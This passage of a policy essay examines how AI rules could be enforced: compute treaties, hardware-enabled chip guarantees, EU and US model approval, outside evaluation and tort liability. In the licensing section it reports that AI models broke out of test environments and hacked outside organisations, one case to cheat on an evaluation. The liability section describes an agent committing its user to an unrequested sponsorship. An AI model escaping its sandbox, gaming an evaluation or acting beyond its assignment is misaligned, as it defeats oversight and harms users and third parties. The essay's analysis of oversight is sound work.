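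The regime would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help developers train models across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The interviewers would need to understand the research well enough to notice an evasive answer. Researchers might move to a country that refused to cooperate. Interviews would also be much less effective if AI systems did the research.

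Finally, each state has to convince its rivals that it is complying. Barnett points out that an honest government could fail to do so if it refused to open its military data centres or classified programmes to inspectors. The START treaties are a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But START inspectors had to count only thousands of weapons, while there are millions of AI chips. Intelligence services would make their own checks, using satellite images, power data and purchase records. States that caught a violator would have to be willing to impose sanctions at first and perhaps use military force in an extreme case.

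Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Barnett nevertheless classes a refusal to accept verification and a lack of deterrence as reversible, because leaders can change their minds. But chips that have spread too widely to track are difficult to bring back under control, and algorithmic progress is almost impossible to undo. Governments could therefore become willing to enforce an agreement after they have lost the capacity to do so.

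### How better algorithms erode a threshold

As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes 10²⁶ / rᵗ. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table shows the requirement at both ends of this range and the number of H100s needed to finish the training run in about a month.

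| Years from now | Operations if needs fall 3 times a year | H100s for a one-month run | Operations if needs fall 60 times a year | H100s for a one-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 2.8 × 10²² | 28 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | fewer than 1 |

At the lower rate, the computing power needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold soon after the second year. At the upper rate, it does so in about seven months, and within three years a single chip is enough. The upper rate calls for caution because it implies a 216,000-fold improvement in three years, and a pace estimated for one period may not last. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by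 a factor of 7.2 on its own.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for states to meet at least once a year to review it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts adjust it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. By the next annual review, the threshold could be three times too high at the lower rate and 60 times too high at the upper rate.

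The computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable but exempt more powerful models than the current threshold does. Even a well-chosen threshold misses some improvements, because additional training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and a developer can also get better results by running a finished model for longer.

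A lower threshold covers smaller clusters, so inspectors have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough power for 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. If one team of inspectors could visit 50 sites a year, visiting 1,000 sites annually would take 20 teams, and visiting 20,000 would take 400.

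Those figures cover only buildings already known to be data centres. A secret site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and use about as much electricity as any one of millions of ordinary businesses.

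At the lower rate of progress, the work of the 100,000-chip cluster in the table could be done with fewer than 10,000 chips after just over two years. The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single open-source analysis, so intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites. But that analysis assumes nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a concealed site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them, and tracking them from now on would limit the number of chips officials would have to search for later.

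Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reply that better algorithms also help developers with the most computing power, who will therefore stay ahead. Regulators could keep their focus on the most advanced models as these improve, and the leading developers could use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to oversee the most capable models of the day, but it does not help Barnett, whose regime is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger. If a model at that level could cause a catastrophe, better models elsewhere might not prevent it.

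### Rules built into the chip

Governments might need fewer inspectors if AI chips enforced the rules themselves. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this second processor. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

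To enforce a training limit, the guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how many operations were used to produce it. As results moved between chips, the processors would add up the receipts. A developer could then prove that a model had stayed below the limit without revealing the exact total or how the training worked. The processors could also block any operation that would take the run over the limit.

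With time-limited licensing, a chip runs, or runs large jobs, only while it holds an unexpired cryptographic licence from some authority. The licence has to expire because an owner could block a shutdown signal but could not forge a renewal. In a related design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

If the hardware worked, it would automate much of the enforcement chain by detecting an attempted violation, applying the rule and stopping the run, so nobody would have to collect a fine. But it could enforce only rules about things a chip can measure. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in software, where the computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

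A state would still have to make manufacturers include the hardware, since developers who wanted to avoid the limit would buy chips without it. It would also have to deal with the chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of these, then recalling some for refitting. Someone would have to hold the keys used to sign licences and rule changes, and protect those keys from theft. Intelligence services would still search for secret data centres.

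Officials would also need to supervise production, in case someone slipped sabotaged chips into a batch. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one device in every thousand. If n devices are sabotaged, the chance of testing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 devices but under 10% for 100. Random sampling is therefore a fair defence against a large secret training run, but it offers little protection against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

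After installation, inspectors would make random visits to look for tampering. The enclosure could erase its secret keys and disable the chip if it detected an intrusion, but people would have to determine whether an attack or an accident was the cause, and who was responsible. Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as breaking it costs companies more than complying, and tampering by a government leaves evidence. That standard makes sense only if inspectors look for the evidence.

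None of this is ready. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, and the ones that need the most human work came out as the most mature:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Customer checks, chip registers, software that checks a chip's location |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
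| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. A limit designed for today's clusters could be badly out of date by the time the chips could enforce it.

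Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. This would make an early agreement possible, but the agreement would depend heavily on trained staff and on governments willing to let them in.

### Who would control the chips

Whoever can withhold a licence can switch off another country's data centres. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot solve. The few states that control chip production, above all the United States, would hold this power, and countries that import chips would have good reason to object. A government could also use the system against academic researchers or political opponents. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse".

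Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to require signatures from several major states for every change to the rules, so that none of them could rewrite the rules alone. For ordinary licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of those states could be enough, so a user would lose access only if all of them refused. The chips could also always allow small jobs and approved models, and the enforcement hardware would stay out of phones and personal computers.

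Shared control creates a risk of deadlock. The rules on the chips would expire after perhaps three months, so that everyone would install the latest version. If the states could not agree on a new version, every chip might shut down, and one government could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules, but they acknowledge that with three states in charge, two could act together against the third. The designers also do not promise that states would accept permanent limits on their own power.

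FlexHEG could also be set up to verify claims without being able to block anything. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new coercive power. It is their best answer to the fear of abuse, but it gives up much of the automation. The chip would produce evidence of compliance, and governments would have to punish anyone who broke the rules or refused to provide that evidence.

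More broadly, FlexHEG's designers argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they believed AI to be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and would then impose some form of control anyway. FlexHEG could make that control more private and easier to share between states. Scher and colleagues similarly defend their treaty by arguing that an unrestricted race to superintelligence could leave power in the hands of one to ten people. Both arguments carry weight for readers who already expect AI to become that dangerous, but those who doubt it would have to accept a new means of control, available to every later government, to guard against something they consider unlikely.

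## Licensing and approval of AI models

A licensing regime requires a company to apply and submit evidence before it releases a model, whereas most rules leave the state to find out afterward whether a company did something wrong. Releasing a model without approval is itself the violation, so violations are fairly easy to detect, at least among companies with known offices and paying customers. The harder task for officials is deciding how dangerous a model is before many people have used it.

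### What each step requires

An agency that licenses models has six jobs, and each needs different skills, access and speed.

| Step | Skill | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define who needs a licence | Enough technical knowledge to choose a measure that tracks danger | Developers' figures on computation, cost or capability | Revisions that keep up with new models |
| Receive evidence | Engineers who notice what a safety report leaves out | Test results, internal records, staff to question | Weeks |
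| Test the model | Specialists in AI, hacking and biology | The model itself, preferably without its safety filters | Days or weeks, since rivals are also about to release |
| Decide | Officials who can weigh uncertain evidence and defend the result in court | The whole file, including trade secrets | A deadline the company can plan around |
| Inspect afterwards | Investigators | Incident reports, whistleblowers, the company's systems | Continuous |
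| Withdraw approval | Lawyers | Legal power over whoever runs the model | Hours or days |

Governments disagree more about defining which developers are covered than about most of the other steps. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks for frontier AI, found that all nine call for developers to write a safety plan, publish at least a summary of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ on which developers this applies to. US state bills tend to set a high threshold for training computation, sometimes with a test of cost or revenue. The EU sets a lower computation threshold and can also designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. Officials can apply a numerical threshold without much expertise, though it goes out of date. Designation can follow the danger more closely, but it requires someone who understands the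 model well enough to defend the choice.

Testing is the step that agencies are most tempted to leave to the developer, which already has the model, the computers and the staff. The developer then chooses the tests, decides how thoroughly to probe the model and interprets the results. An agency that only reads the developer's report can check whether it is complete but can't tell whether a better test would have found a problem, which leaves the judging step of the enforcement chain to the developer.

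US legislators have wavered on whether to require outside evaluation. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required it, but the signed version dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, in July 2025 and later removed it. Developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory.

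### The EU AI Act since August 2026

The EU has the most developed system for overseeing frontier models. Its AI Act mostly imposes duties and does not require a general licence, so a company can release a general-purpose model in Europe without prior approval. The company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model may pose systemic risk, the company must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these duties.

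The Act comes closer to licensing in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or credit scoring. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, an independent body has to assess some of these systems before sale, including certain biometric systems. But EU legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

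On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the duties on their developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding without formally finding that the company broke the law.

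The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would be more than 9 billion euros. By Becker's arithmetic, if a company of that size stood to gain 500 million euros by skimping on safety tests, a maximum fine would deter it once the chance of punishment passed about 6%. The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, so in practice the chance would have to be higher. Still, the penalties are large enough to offset a good deal of weakness elsewhere. A more serious doubt is whether the office can prove that a company's tests were inadequate.

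### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the office, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

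More than 30 companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published their training summaries.

The requests followed two security incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Because both incidents happened during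 the companies' own testing, a licence required only for releasing a model would not have covered them.

The EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI, but it is not clear how. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be right, since a confidential notice to the Commission might not have reached a member of Parliament, or might have come after the blog post.

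The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies hold nearly all the evidence needed to answer these questions.

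Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made the same complaint in an open letter that Uuk describes. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use its powers to evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market.

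So far the office has started gently. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Commission began similarly with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Christoph writes that it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, and argues that the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office's letters may have the same effect, but the team that enforces the platform law had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

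### Who does the work in Brussels

According to Stan, the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or included different staff.

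Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives the latest combined figure of 71 employees in the two units that share most of the enforcement, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts during 2027. That would bring the total to about 111, little more than half of the 200 that Axel Voss, a member of Parliament who worked on the Act, had wanted in the two units by the end of 2025. Christoph cites a less demanding recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain, which calls for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

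Pay is only one of the EU AI Office's hiring problems. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, reported that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Applicants also had to be EU citizens, and recruitment took so many months that some accepted other jobs while they waited. The office then had more than 125 people and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's later figure of just over 140 suggests that it fell short.

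Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no AI law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality. Its initial budget of £100 million was more than twice that of the EU's AI Office. The EU's staff shortage is partly its own doing, because its legislators could change the pay scales and nationality rules. It would be harder to solve the shortage of European specialists, many of whom move to the United States or prefer to work in cities such as London and Paris.

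The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. They can help with difficult questions, but they can't replace permanent staff who follow a company from one model to the next.

### Late national authorities

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, as opposed to the models underneath them. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose one authority to check products on the market and another to oversee the bodies that assess high-risk systems beforehand. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026.

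By 17 June, nine of the 27 EU countries had designated both kinds of authority, twelve had made partial progress, and six had appointed neither, according to the Future of Life Institute. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published in September, maps 72 bodies in 30 countries, but three of those countries are outside the EU, and some of the authorities do not yet appear on the Commission's lists. It also assigns a central authority to Austria, Belgium and Estonia, where the institute had found in June that governments had not formally appointed one. The June figures are therefore the latest usable count of formal designations.

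Crowded legislative calendars, arguments over which ministry gets the job, and low priority are more likely causes of the delay than a lack of state capacity. Austria, Belgium and Germany are richer than Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta and have plenty of experienced regulators. Yet the three smaller countries had finished by June, while Austria and Belgium had appointed nobody and Germany's law had not yet passed parliament. Large countries do, however, have more existing agencies to coordinate.

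Postponing the high-risk rules gives the late countries time to catch up but also removes some of the pressure on them. Their lateness already matters because bans on practices such as social scoring, and new duties to label AI-generated content, apply now and depend partly on national authorities. The Commission can bring an infringement case against a government that fails to appoint an authority, but this would do little to make the new authority competent.

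### Approval without a licensing law in the United States

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in 2026 its government began deciding when some of them could go on sale. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, and it later signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then started to consider reviewing new models before release.

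On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It told the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to ask whether their unreleased model qualified (Reddy 2026, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*).

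Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. According to CSIS, the directive blocked access for people who were not US citizens. The public lost access altogether, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's citizenship. The company restored both models on 1 July.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request and against the company's own plans. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

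These events show that a government needs few staff to stop a model when the developer is a large company under its jurisdiction. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within days of the order, while its investigation of Megaspeed had been running since 2024. Anthropic's models ran on servers the company controlled, and it had too much to lose to ignore an order, whereas Megaspeed's chips could have been anywhere. The department also did not need to discover the model's abilities, because Anthropic had announced them.

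It is much harder to tell whether the government judged the models well. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond, lets officials share test results only "as appropriate", and gives developers little opportunity to contest a finding that their model is covered.

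Critics on both the left and the right describe the order as having created an involuntary approval regime. Conner wrote both the Lawfare article and the one from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so the two count as one opinion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order the same way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had less to do with security than with a feud over military use of Claude. The government may have had good security reasons that it could not disclose, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful decision from a vindictive one.

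Secrecy also wastes enforcement capacity, because companies that can't see a rule have to ask officials about every release, and a newcomer may not know that it should ask. Most companies can check their own compliance with a published rule, which lets officials concentrate on doubtful cases. Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, the government could keep its tests classified but publish a screen based on computing power or capability, much as export rules give public performance limits for chips.

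Just Security, a law and policy journal, raises the opposite objection, that a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". The export controls on Anthropic suggest that the government can bind such a developer, but only if the administration in office wants to. A later administration could stop asking for access without repealing anything, and the companies would have no duty to offer it.

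### How much an outside reviewer can establish

Even a willing agency with good access might not reach a confident judgment. The best evidence for this comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. The report claimed that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

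METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

The review also shows how much an assessment depends on access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic let METR see examples withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on the published report would have had too favourable a view. Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing the unflattering material, since it had no obligation to do so.

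METR could stop at a best guess, but a licensing authority has to approve or refuse a model. Its decision would depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Evidence that is "far from adequate" means refusal if the developer must show that the model is safe, but approval if the government must show that it is dangerous. When nobody can measure the risk well, this legal choice may affect the decision more than the test results do.

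METR's reasoning also goes out of date quickly. If today's models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, each substantially stronger model needs a new assessment, and an approval given in July is weak evidence that a model released in November is safe. Drug regulators, by contrast, can rely on a successful trial for years because the drug stays the same.

### Two proposals from Anthropic

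Anthropic has made two legislative proposals, which would require very different things of the government. The first is a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and said would change.

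A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

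| | Leaked bill | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators who need no licence | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the companies |
| When the government can step in | When it can prove imminent catastrophe | Before or during risky training |
| What the government would mainly need | Lawyers and expert witnesses who can persuade a judge | Permanent technical staff with close access to each company |

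The leaked bill needs the smaller agency, but that agency could seldom use the power the bill would give it. If METR, after seeing unpublished material, could neither confirm nor rule out misalignment with confidence, government lawyers would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and by the time they could, it might be too late to prevent it. The court requirement would, however, protect companies from the kind of abuse that critics of the June export controls fear. A law could keep that protection and lower the standard, for instance by letting officials suspend a model for a few weeks while a judge considers the evidence.

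Amodei's plan would handle incidents like the Hugging Face attack better, because evaluators inside a company could see what happens before release. It would also require far more skilled people. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, so an agency would have to rotate them.

The waiting period seems to take few resources to enforce, but it would be useful only if someone could assess the model in that time. The AI Office sent its first questions on 24 August, and Uuk reported on its follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, 92 days later. At that pace, even a 90-day waiting period could end before the regulator received its second set of answers.

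Both proposals come from Anthropic, a company that the law would regulate. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would be writing rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't. But the November plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, a power that a company would be unlikely to seek if it only wanted an advantage.

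### Would a small agency be enough?

Supporters of licensing often argue that a small agency could do the job because there are so few frontier developers. Belfield, for example, refers to five to ten companies. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. The AI Office could write to every developer that mattered within three weeks, and the US government managed two of the year's most important releases with almost no formal process. Large fines also encourage companies to police themselves, which saves officials work.

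The number of developers mainly affects how hard it is to find violations and impose sanctions. It has little effect on how long it takes to evaluate each model. If ten developers each released four significant models a year, and testing each model took six people two months, the testing would require 40 full-time staff, roughly the whole safety unit of the AI Office. Nobody would be left to read safety reports, investigate incidents or prepare court cases. If developers released models twice as often, the work would double even if no new companies entered the market.

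These numbers are only illustrative, and an agency could save effort by testing minor updates lightly. It could also use AI to run many of the tests, though it would then need people who could tell when the results were wrong. Britain's 90 technical staff are a rough guide to the size of a serious government testing team, but they do not have to issue decisions that a company's lawyers will challenge. A licensing agency for frontier AI would probably need a few hundred people, far fewer than a tax office employs. But it would have to recruit them from the same small group of specialists that the companies want, at salaries that few governments have been willing to pay.

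## Liability for harm caused by AI

A licensing agency has to judge a model before it has harmed anyone, whereas liability law applies after the harm. Victims then do much of the enforcement, because they usually know that something has gone wrong and have a reason to sue. No agency has to search for violations, and the courts that hear the cases already exist.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that tort law, under which people sue for wrongful harm, should come first and other rules should fill the gaps. Regulators would have to write and update rules for a technology that the companies understand far better, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for safety measures that no regulator has thought of. Juries also decide after a system has failed, so they can learn about the danger from the failure.

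Liability still requires a lot from the state, because victims take over only detection, the first step of enforcement, and courts have to handle the rest.

### From injury to lawsuit

Harm can also be hard to detect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) notes that tort law handles diffuse harms badly, because victims may hardly be aware of them and often can't tell who caused them. Weil accepts that lawsuits can't deal with political disinformation.

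Victims who do know about the harm may find that suing isn't worth the cost. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the example of a passenger whose airline owes him $50 and whose lawyer would charge $500. The paper is about AI systems that give legal advice, which people often use because they can't afford a lawyer. These users are therefore badly placed to sue when the advice is wrong. Many providers also include a broad liability waiver in their terms of service.

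The next task is to identify who is responsible, which is harder when an AI agent acts over many steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he had not requested and the developer had not specifically foreseen. Yao suggests that courts use the interaction log to find the point where the agent went beyond its assignment. This is sensible, but if the log is on the developer's servers, a court must be able to make the developer preserve and produce it. A California law, AB 316, stops companies from defending themselves simply by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not settle how a user and a developer should divide the cost of the harm.

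The claimant then has to prove cause and, under ordinary negligence law, fault. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that fault is hard to prove because the claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current US law "don't build the system" does not count. Finding such a precaution takes an expert who understands the model, and probably access to the company's records.

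Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault but must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. US courts already apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil thinks that courts or legislatures could extend it to AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control. This would spare judges from having to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

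### Europe's rules on evidence

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help claimants prove their cases. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the AI system had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The announcement came just after the US vice president had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but one of the European Parliament's own committees had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The official withdrawal notice was published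 on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

The EU has adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The directive counts software and AI systems as products and extends liability to more companies in the supply chain (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). This wider liability could give a claimant someone to sue inside the EU when the developer is abroad.

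The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must put them into national law by 9 December. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to pass their laws in the autumn. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

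The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, but it gives judges more to do. They must be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. Judges can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and they must decide when proof is that difficult.

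One defence that could matter a great deal for AI lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Germany allows this defence, while Finland excludes it. An AI developer in Germany could argue that nobody yet knew how to find the flaw, and the court would then have to assess the state of AI research.

### Winning a case and collecting nothing

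A victim who wins a lawsuit still has to collect the damages. If the company refuses to pay, court officers can seize its property, but only within the court's jurisdiction. If the property is in another country, the victim has to ask a court there to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but he concedes it may not be feasible. Clearview's unpaid European fines show that even government regulators have trouble collecting across borders.

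The company may also be unable to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for all the harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, L is the harm and y is the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises

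x + p(x) · L

but an uninsured injurer under strict liability who cares only about the average outcome minimises

x + p(x) · y

An injurer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care. It may also go ahead with a project it should have abandoned.

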